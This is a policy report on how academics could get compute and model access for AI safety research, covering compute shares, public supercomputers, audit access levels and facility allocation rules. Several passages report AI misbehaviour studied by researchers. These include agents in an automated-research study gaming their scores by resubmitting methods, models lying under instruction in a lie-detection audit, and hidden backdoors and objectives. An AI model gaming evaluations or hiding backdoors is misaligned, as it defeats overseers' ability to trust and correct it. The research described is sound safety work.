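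The lab's total compute doubles every six months, and without intervention the lab reaches its most capable system in 18 months. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving its share of compute slows it by about 29%, and the lab finishes 4.1 months later. Safety research builds knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. It also has diminishing returns, so doubling its share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the learning at the 5% share needs no dedicated compute.

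Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately but keeps the lab on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows the lab, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. The lab also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. They may wait longer for extra compute too, because the lab frees the chips used for capability research when the final system is complete. Gan compares the two sources by how much risk each removes per unit of service customers lose.

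The answer in the baseline depends on how many of the released chips can serve customers. Let *i* be customers' share of compute just before the finish and *j* their share just after it. The model values service by the square root of its quantity, so finishing raises that value by a proportion of √(*j*/*i*) − 1. Gan examines an allocation in which safety has grown to 14.8% and customers have fallen to 35.2%. If customers then get 95% of the compute, finishing raises the value of their service by 64%, so delay loses a lot of value. If their share can only return to 45%, the gain is 13%. Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research lose equal value when the gain is 34%, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5% after the finish. Above that, taking it from customers loses less value, and below it the reverse is true.

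With the baseline limit on lost service, raising safety's share to 14.8% by reducing service to customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%, because the findings can be used for more of the 18 months and customers lose less when compute is scarce and models are weaker. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

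These percentages depend on assumptions about risk that nobody can check. The 75% and the 18 months both come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the early safety work reduces it to 14%, and the choice between customers and research stays the same.

That choice also depends on other assumptions. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source regardless of how many chips customers could use. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went on something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should slow capability research rather than ration customers further. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64%. The result also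 changes if the value of extra service to customers falls faster or more slowly than the square root implies.

The model makes several other simplifications. It includes only one lab and represents that lab's rivals as a deadline. The lab's stock of compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does, and the regulator can always tell how the lab is using its chips. In the baseline, the danger ends when the final system is complete. The model measures service as an index rather than in money, so a legislature cannot use it to work out who would bear the financial cost.

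Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a reserved academic share would slow capability research or reduce service to customers. At the allocation Gan examines, taking one percentage point of compute from capability research delays the finish by 0.11 months, or about three days. Taking it from customers instead reduces their service over the 18 months by 1.26%. These losses would be about the same whether the compute went to universities or to the lab's own safety team. The benefits might be smaller or slower with universities, because the model assumes that safety knowledge reduces risk immediately, while academics have to publish their results and persuade the lab to use them.

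### Proposals for a fixed share

Other proposals specify a share. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Budgets also cover salaries, so a company could reach a third partly by hiring safety staff and still give them few chips.

The AI Futures Project proposes requiring each AI company to devote a minimum share of its compute to "transparent" safety research, starting at about 5% and possibly rising later to 25%. At 25%, another 70% of the company's compute would have to serve outside customers, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The aim is to slow AI development as well as to support safety work.

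"Transparent" here means that the company publishes the results and, with limited exceptions, the code. The group expects regulators to have great difficulty telling safety research from capability research, since most projects contain some of both. Publication reduces the need to tell them apart, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start at 5% because a share that small would do little harm even if all of it went to capability research.

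A company that has to publish its code may keep its most advanced methods out of safety experiments, which could make the experiments less relevant to its real systems. The proposal therefore lets researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold particular details.

Companies could also meet the minimum by donating the compute to AI safety nonprofits. This option is the closest the proposal comes to academic access, but the proposal does not mention universities or set rules for choosing recipients. If a company gave away a fifth of its 5%, outsiders would receive 1% of its compute, as much as in the worked example above. But the company could keep the full 5% for its own staff, so the minimum does not guarantee academics any compute.

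### Why shares are hard to police

OpenAI's experience shows that pledging a percentage of compute does not guarantee that researchers will receive it. In July 2023 the company pledged 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders had left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that it had been struggling for compute. People familiar with the team told Fortune that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and never came close to providing the 20%.

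The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company's compute doubled every year, 20% of its original stock would be little more than 1% of the total after four years. A law that set a share would have to require regular recalculation, perhaps every quarter.

Anthropic has published a smaller figure for work already under way, estimating that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If research and development used 70% of the company's total compute, safety's share of that total would have been about 4%.

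Even the 6% is uncertain. According to Gan, it is based on best-effort labels for a single week, and Anthropic runs its compute as one pool that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic may therefore be unable to state its safety share precisely, and an auditor could not verify it without records that the company does not yet keep. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the embedded evaluators it has promised will monitor figures of this kind.

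*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research and development, to safety and to customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. A law reserving 1% of capacity for academics would need part of this system, because nobody can enforce a percentage without knowing the total.

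The auditors would still have to decide what belongs in each category, and companies would have reason to relabel their work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make the model safer, and certainly makes it easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can separate such cases perfectly. For a rule that limits capability research, they would rather count too much work as capability research than too little. The same approach would suit a minimum safety share, because it would stop companies from filling the quota with doubtful cases.

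Academic access avoids some of these problems. An auditor can check that a university received its GPU-hours without judging whether its experiments are really about safety. The researchers can also confirm the delivery themselves, and they will complain if the chips are old or the queue is too long. A company's own safety team has less freedom to complain in public.

No company is yet required to set aside a safety share or an academic share. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no amount of compute for safety research, and Gan points out that it does not settle which other use should give up compute for it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the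 White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Such a regulation could include either share, but the companies have not agreed to set aside compute for either purpose.

### Public purchase in India, Britain and two American states

Governments can avoid these arguments about percentages by paying for the compute themselves. Researchers then owe nothing to an AI company, and a public body or the universities decide who gets computing time. But the public bears the risk that the chips will soon be out of date. Like a levy, a public machine gives no access to closed models, so it is mainly useful to researchers who train or study open-weight models.

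Under the IndiaAI Mission, private cloud companies bid to supply GPUs, and the Indian government pays up to 40% of the bill for eligible researchers, students and start-ups. By late 2025 the scheme had signed up about 38,000 GPUs, and the government advertised a subsidised price of 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. At that price, $20,000 buys almost 27,000 hours, compared with 8,000 at $2.50 an hour. Competition between the bidders also makes it harder for them to inflate the price before the subsidy. But users still pay the rest of the bill, so the scheme again leaves out groups with no money.

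Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers free time on public supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, its largest machine when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, about a fifth more than the 4,570 GPUs in the worked example. The machine cost about £225 million, or roughly $1.25 per GPU-hour if it ran constantly for five years. That is half the assumed rental price, though the £225 million may not cover all the electricity and staff. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

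When compute time is free, it matters more who may apply and on what conditions. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues recommended tiered access to compute and a duty on providers to check who their customers are. They also asked the government to help academics gain access to large trained models.

New York's Empire AI is a consortium of universities with a shared computing centre in Buffalo. It began with more than $400 million from the state, its members and private donors. Its first machine opened in 2024 with roughly a hundred H100s, which was small compared with Isambard-AI. The consortium planned much larger ones. Researchers get access through their university's membership, so the scheme does little for academics at colleges outside it. Researchers elsewhere in the country can apply to the federal National AI Research Resource.

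California has moved more slowly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The act does not pay for any chips, and it made even the planning depend on a separate funding decision.

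## What compute and model access different safety research needs

Levies and public supercomputers can give academics GPU-hours, but some safety research needs access to a particular company's model far more than it needs chips. How much a compute mandate would achieve depends on which experiments researchers want to run and how well downloadable models can substitute for those that companies don't release.

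### Levels of access

Researchers commonly describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains what each involves for outsiders who test a model for dangerous abilities.

With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the replies. She may also get unusual privileges, such as seeing the model's chain of thought, using a helpful-only version or copies saved at different points in training, or turning off the filters on requests and replies. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, and lets her fine-tune the model (train it further) on her own examples. With white-box access, she can read and change all the activations, compute gradients, and fine-tune the model towards any goal she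 can write as a formula. A company could offer much of this through an API without giving her a copy of the parameters.

Charnock and colleagues define three "access levels" that combine model access, information and time. At Level 1, an evaluator gets black-box access and basic facts, such as which topics the company left out of the training data. Level 2 adds grey-box access and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests. Both levels allow at least 20 business days. Level 3 adds white-box access, the full internal test reports and more time.

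Companies have often given less than Level 1. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues found no case of a company giving outsiders white-box access to a closed model, but they relied on public documents and could have missed private arrangements. They consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They also match the three levels to standards in the EU Code of Practice, based on their own reading of the Code.

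### Four kinds of research

| Kind of research | Access it usually needs | What uses the compute | Usual bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Black-box, sometimes to a helpful-only version | Running the model many times | Compute (as credits) for models on sale, access for the rest |
| Interpretability | Activations at least, often full white-box | Holding a large model in memory | Access for closed models, compute for large open ones |
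| Training experiments | Parameters the researcher can change | Training many versions | Compute |
| Tests of deployed systems | The product as customers use it, and records of that use | Running the product, usually a small cost | Data held by the company |

In behavioural testing, researchers put a model in many situations and record what it does. Rare behaviour makes this expensive. If a model helps with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. That costs $300 at one cent per query, or $300,000 if the model is run as an agent at $10 per attempt. Access to the model's word probabilities can reduce this cost, because the tester can calculate how likely a particular harmful reply is without waiting for it to appear. However, this only works for wordings she thinks of, and it is less useful for an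 agent that takes hundreds of steps.

Interpretability research traces a model's behaviour to the calculations inside it, so researchers need access to the model's activations. If the model is closed, they don't have that access, and more compute can't replace it.

Training experiments can often use an open-weight model, so compute is the main constraint. Access becomes a problem when the experiment concerns a company's own training. A group that wants to know which stage of training made a commercial model deceptive would need the company's data and copies of the model saved at different points in training.

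Researchers who test a deployed system are testing the whole product. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure, which may include several models as well as processing before and after them. A researcher who gets a refusal from a chatbot therefore can't tell whether it came from the model or a filter. With an ordinary account, researchers can test what the product does, but they can't measure how often it harms real users, because only the company has those users' conversations. The company may also replace the model partway through a study, which may prevent other researchers from repeating it.

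### Trading access for data or compute

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor who lacks one resource can make up for it with another. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to answer an audit question from the parts of the target model available to it. They varied access, data and compute together.

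Access was how far into the target the probe could read. At the lowest level, it could read only the final answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind that answer, and further levels added the hidden layers (the successive stages of calculation inside the network), starting with the one nearest the output. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the number of parameters in the probe.

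| | Estimating unfairness | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
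| Measure of success | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated answer) than to a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Goyal and colleagues ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, then drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits. If a curve joins a point with deep access and few queries to one with shallow access and many queries, an auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries. The curves use the run that scored best on the test data out of each 64, which somewhat overstates the probes' performance, but a better-designed probe might perform better with the same resources.

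The unfairness task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, |E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 0]|, where *a* marks the group. If a classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. A larger probe reduced the estimation error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because an auditor can measure the gap by collecting enough of the model's outputs.

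In the manipulation task, an imaginary developer received a query and sometimes reported the model's response to a similar input that led to the opposite answer. Probes given only the final answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, so the average with full access was still only about 0.69. Extra queries stopped helping after about 100 per model.

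The lie-detection task used real language models. Each model judged whether factual statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive, and a wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. Without access to hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the AUROC by 0.17, to 0.90. A probe with access to one hidden layer reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts, that probe reached 0.98. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

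Results for individual models differed widely from these averages. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which extra data could fully replace access to the hidden layers. A rule that set auditors' access based on results from Gemma could give them far too little access to audit Mistral.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model changed its usual answer when the user had harmful intentions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Adding transcripts often made results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, probably because the probes overfitted to the kind they were trained on. An auditor might do better by training on more kinds of lie, but the experiment only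 added more transcripts of the same kind.

### What the probes leave out

The compute measured in these results has little to do with the GPU-hours a mandate would supply. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, one five-thousandth as many as Pythia-1B, and could be trained on an ordinary laptop. Most of the computation in the lie-detection study presumably went into running models of up to 72 billion parameters to collect their hidden layers, which the compute axis doesn't include. The finding that more compute helped little is therefore no reason to give alignment researchers fewer GPUs.

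Goyal and colleagues also did not test access to a model's parameters or training data, which may be more valuable than any access they did test. They cite an auditing game, a contest in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with both the parameters and the training data found it, while a team with only API access did not. This suggests that the additional access helps, but few teams took part, and because the successful team had both, it is unclear which mattered more. They also cite a comparison in which lie detectors with internal access were only slightly better than those without.

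Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical about substitutes for access. They argue that some flaws, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), are very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data. But they accept that access to word probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period, because each query yields more information. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Goyal and colleagues found good substitutes when the outputs already contained the answer, while an auditor looking for a backdoor might never see it in the outputs.

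### Open-weight models as substitutes

Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it. In December 2026 the best of these models were close to the best closed models on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first closed model on public sale to reach its score on a common index. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

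Other measures show open models lagging further behind. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to the tests they can see. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, published by physicists in October 2026, describes open models as "qualitatively less useful" for general work in theoretical physics and gives the usual estimate of the lag as six months to a year.

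Even if open models lag closed ones by a year, that is short compared with a doctorate, so a student who wants to understand how language models represent a lie, or why a certain penalty makes them more deceptive, can reasonably study an open model such as Kimi. But she can't use Kimi to check a claim about Claude, because the two may have very different safety training even if their scores are similar. Studying open models also reveals new dangers late, since a closed model may be able to plan a cyberattack months before an open one can. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so outsiders can't measure how far open models lag behind the most advanced systems.

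Large open models are also hard to run. Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 2.2 terabytes, so a researcher would need 28 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. A project with the nine GPUs from the earlier example would have to compress the model heavily, which might alter the behaviour under study.

### Sharing one copy of a large model

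The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service, lets many academics use the same loaded copy of a model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer with a program called NNsight, which turns it into a list of values to read or change at particular points in the model. NNsight sends the list to a server where the model is already running. The server reads or changes those values during the model's normal calculation and returns only the ones she asked for.

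In one example, a researcher gives a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters the words "The truth is the" and increases the activation of three neurons in one of its layers. The model then produces a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment takes three lines of code, and the researcher doesn't have to load the model herself. On a conventional supercomputer, each research group would have to load its own copy and spread it across the machines.

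A survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggests that researchers need engineering help as well as compute. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, even though much better open models already existed. They suspect that engineering difficulties were part of the reason. If so, a university given plenty of GPU-hours might still study small models unless it also received software and staff.

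NDIF is less suited to training experiments. NNsight can express changes to a model's parameters, but a group that retrains a large model needs its own version of the changed parameters, which reduces the saving from sharing. NDIF also hosts only open-weight models, but a company could offer a similar interface to a closed one, and NDIF's developers hoped their design would become a standard for this kind of access. A law requiring companies to offer such an interface would give interpretability researchers access to the internals of closed models, which extra GPU-hours can't provide.

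### What small models can show

Training experiments on small models can produce useful methods with little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Five agents, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single H200 GPU, and used the scores to choose the next attempt.

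The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures on a test they had never seen, while largely preserving the models' general abilities. For the seven failures on which human researchers also proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison was uneven because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 monitored runs, for example by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and those runs were excluded.

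In a study like this one, a university group might run out of credits for the agents long before it ran out of GPU time. About 150 half-hour attempts take 75 GPU-hours of training per failure, or roughly $190 at $2.50 an hour, excluding testing. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost $960, nearly all of OpenAI's $1,000 research award.

The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained. That is encouraging, but a frontier model may be hundreds of times larger than a model with 2 billion parameters. The experiments covered failures that public tests can already measure. Small models may be incapable of subtler failures, such as behaving well only when they recognise a test.

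Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a frontier model. They used another Claude model as the researcher and trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored close to the released model on the ten failures. This suggests that the automated search works at that scale, but it doesn't show that a method found in a small model would work unchanged in a large one. The experiment also required an unfinished Claude model, which Anthropic's researchers had but a university would not.

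### Small "analog" models

*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi et al., 2025) proposes a law that would give academics a closer substitute for such models. Any company that released a frontier model would also have to publish a small open-weight version of it within one to three months. This "analog" would have a similar design and 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The company would train it on the same data, then train it to imitate the large model, a process called distillation. Researchers could examine the analog without the company's permission and offer their findings for use on the original.

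The proposal would protect researchers' freedom, because the company would not choose who could download the analog or what they published. But the evidence that findings transfer is weak. The researchers behind the proposal, who work at the AI company Martian, cite an experiment with "steering vectors", adjustments to a model's activations that change its behaviour. A vector from a model with half a billion parameters also worked in models with 1.5 and 3 billion. It cut the rate at which a backdoor was active from nearly 100% to under 5%. In another experiment, vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion.

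Both experiments cost under $80 in GPU time, so academics could easily do more of them. However, the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The paper also cites work showing that models with 1 to 70 billion parameters represent words in similar ways. This makes transfer across larger size differences more plausible, but it does not show that a safety fix would still work in the larger model.

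Their cost estimate of $92,759 for an analog with 8 billion parameters is probably too low as well. It includes 5,700 GPU-hours to train the analog from scratch. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). At 400 trillion useful operations per second, 5,700 GPU-hours would cover about 170 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, on about 15 trillion. If an analog had to learn from that much data, training would take about 500,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.25 million at $2.50 an hour. A frontier company could still easily afford this.

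The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies can't take back open-weight models once people have downloaded them, and the same applies to analogs. If an analog turned out to be dangerous, the company could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone use it. The proposal requires a security check before release, and an analog would be much less capable than the original model. Because an analog would differ from the original, a researcher could use it to develop a test for deception but would have to run that test on the original to learn whether the original deceives people.

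### Why companies restrict access

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders full access to a model. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out parts of a model's design, such as the width of its layers, from the word probabilities it returns. Full activations and gradients reveal more, and in some cases might let an attacker reconstruct parameters. An evaluator who works for several companies could also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another.

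Even black-box access has risks. Goyal and colleagues point to research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities. A rival can copy a model through distillation, which means collecting many of its replies and training another model on them. A safety researcher who sends 100,000 varied questions may look like such a rival to the company's security staff, especially if she also wants the chain of thought. Helpful-only models carry a further risk, because a malicious evaluator could use one to plan a real cyberattack.

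The risk therefore depends on what a researcher can take away as well as how deeply she can inspect the model. A study of word probabilities on 500 fixed questions gives someone trying to copy the model very little, while unlimited black-box queries could give them a great deal. A rule that treated black-box access as safe and white-box access as dangerous would get some cases wrong.

### Secure rooms, staged access and vetted APIs

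Other industries have long let outsiders inspect sensitive material, and Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing their methods. Evaluators could work in a room at the company, with screened staff and no wireless connection for their own devices. Their accounts could expire automatically and give access only to what the task requires, and the company could log everything they do. Evaluators could also sign confidentiality agreements.

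A secure room works well for a short inspection of training data or internal reports, but much less well for a doctorate, because a student can't spend three years in a company's office. Being on site doesn't guarantee deep access either. Outside investigators who examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face worked at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent academics from publishing, depending on who decides what counts as confidential.

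An API for vetted researchers is more promising for long projects. It could return activations and accept fine-tuning jobs while the parameters stayed on the company's servers. The lie-detection study suggests that such an API might not need to reveal very much. Its probes received only an average over the whole reply, which Goyal and colleagues had compressed to 256 numbers, rather than each hidden layer in full. A company could offer similar summaries to a wide group of researchers and give full activations only to those who showed they needed them. Staged access would be enough for some lie detectors, but probably not for someone tracing a behaviour step by step.

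Researchers would also have to trust the company running the API. It could see every experiment, including ones designed to expose its mistakes, and might return answers from a safer model than the one its customers use. In the manipulation study, probes limited to final answers could not detect substituted responses. That study tested tiny classifiers with yes-or-no outputs, and a language model's replies contain far more clues. Even so, it would help if a regulator could verify on the company's servers that researchers were getting the same model as customers.

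Technical methods might eventually protect both companies and researchers. For example, a researcher can run a test in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, without seeing the model's parameters or showing the company her questions. Charnock and colleagues think these tools still need to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them for very large models.

### The US government as gatekeeper

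Even a willing company may not be free to give researchers its newest model. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to show powerful new models to the government before release. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence, and Just Security argues that the president would have needed authority from an existing or new law to create one.

The government nevertheless restricted several models that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm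 RANE (2026). OpenAI released the models broadly in July.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government also began deciding that month who could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes for cybersecurity, based on two anonymous sources quoted by CNBC. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The government finished its framework for testing new models in August but had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

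Some of these restrictions were temporary, and by December anyone could again buy access to a Fable model. But they make it harder to promise academics early access. A university can't apply for a place on a list whose rules are secret, and a researcher who depends on a new model could suddenly lose it. Foreign researchers are at particular risk, since the June controls barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Many university research groups include students from abroad. A law that gave academics a right to use frontier models would have to specify whether it covered those students and whether export controls could override it.

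## How shared scientific facilities divide scarce time

The facilities that own telescopes and supercomputers publish their rules for dividing time among outside scientists, and have refined those rules over decades. A university can't plan research around an early-access list whose rules are secret, so a compute mandate would need similar rules.

### The user-facility model

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns supercomputers, X-ray sources and other installations that no single university could afford. It runs many of them as user facilities, which outside researchers apply to use. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a user facility must be open to researchers regardless of nationality or employer, allocate its time by merit review and give users enough support to work safely and efficiently. Use is free for researchers who intend to publish their results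 openly, but anyone who wants to keep the results private pays the full cost.

This payment rule would suit a compute mandate. It would stop an academic from using free GPU-hours to build a product for her start-up, and nobody would have to judge whether her subject was commercial. It would need an exception for results that are too dangerous to publish in full, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon. Otherwise universities would have to pay for the most sensitive safety tests.

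DOE's largest supercomputing programme, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), awards time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory. Its call for 2027 opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June. Applicants explain the science, state how much time they need and give evidence that their software will run well on the machine.

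International panels, one for each discipline, then judge each proposal's science and team, while staff at the computing centres check whether the project is technically ready. An awards committee of facility managers makes the final choice, relying mainly on the panels' rankings. Winners normally hear in November and start in January, once their universities have signed a user agreement.

INCITE assigns each project a specialist who knows both the field and the machine. In return, the project's leader submits reports, typically every quarter, and credits the facility in publications. Awards last up to three years, but reviewers check each year whether the project has met its milestones, and a project that falls behind can lose its computing time. A multi-year award still gives a doctoral student more security than credits that expire after 12 months.

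### Dividing a supercomputer's year

INCITE allocates up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which serves DOE's own priorities, usually gets about 20%, as does a reserve that each centre's director controls.

| Route | Usual share | Who decides | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Facility managers, guided by peer review | Very large projects lasting one to three years |
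| ALCC | About 20% | DOE, after peer review | One-year projects that serve the department's priorities |
| Director's discretionary time | About 20% | The computing centre | Trial runs, preparation and urgent work |

ALCC is open to scientists in industry, universities and the national laboratories, and its one-year awards begin in July (insideHPC, *ALCF Computing Time Awarded to 16 projects*, 2021). Researchers can apply for discretionary time year-round, and many use it to adapt their software and collect the performance data that an INCITE proposal needs.

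INCITE awards are far larger than most safety research needs. The programme expects to give each project between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, where a node is one of the thousands of linked computers that make up a supercomputer. Each node on Frontier has four GPUs, so 500,000 node-hours is 2 million GPU-hours, or 25 times what each project received in the earlier example of a 1% duty.

Competition for this time has increased. INCITE supported 75 of 143 proposals (52%) for 2026, according to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026). HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* reported that it supported 75 of 108 (69%) for 2024. Over the same period, the time requested rose from 103.5 million node-hours to more than 141 million. Frontier, Aurora and the smaller Polaris have roughly 20,600 nodes between them, so 60% of their time for a full year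 would be about 108 million node-hours. Researchers therefore asked for about 30% more than INCITE could have given them even if the machines had never stopped for maintenance.

INCITE is harder to enter than its success rate of about half suggests, because groups that can't produce the performance data are unlikely to apply. The programme commits 10% of its time to an early-career track, partly to bring in new people. The track is open to researchers who earned their doctorates within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same reviews as everyone else's, but the programme's managers consider them separately. Fourteen of the 75 projects for 2026 came through this track.

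The yearly schedule suits astrophysics better than the study of new AI models. A researcher who wanted to examine a model released in July 2026 would have missed the June deadline. If the next call kept the same dates, she could not start until January 2028, and by then the company might have replaced the model several times.

### Small awards for newcomers

ACCESS, a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), allocates time on academic supercomputers and requires much less paperwork for small requests. Its smallest tier, Explore, offers up to 400,000 credits, which researchers exchange for time on a machine of their choice. Applicants submit only a short project description, and graduate students can apply in their own names. The next tier, Discover, offers up to 1.5 million credits for a one-page proposal. Accelerate offers up to 3 million for a three-page proposal that a panel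 reviews. Maximize has no fixed upper limit, but it requires a full proposal, and researchers can apply only twice a year.

Under the tiers, larger requests get more scrutiny. A student can find out in days whether her experiment works, then use the results to apply for a larger allocation. If the experiment fails, the programme has lost little. A tiered system would suit a compute mandate well, because many alignment experiments start with a few hundred GPU-hours on a small model.

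Simple applications may not be enough to spread computing time widely. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, but that researchers at R1 universities, those officially classed as the most research-intensive, made up about 71% of users of these national resources from 2014 to 2023 and received roughly three quarters of the computing time. ACCESS replaced an earlier programme in 2022, so most of these figures predate its tiers.

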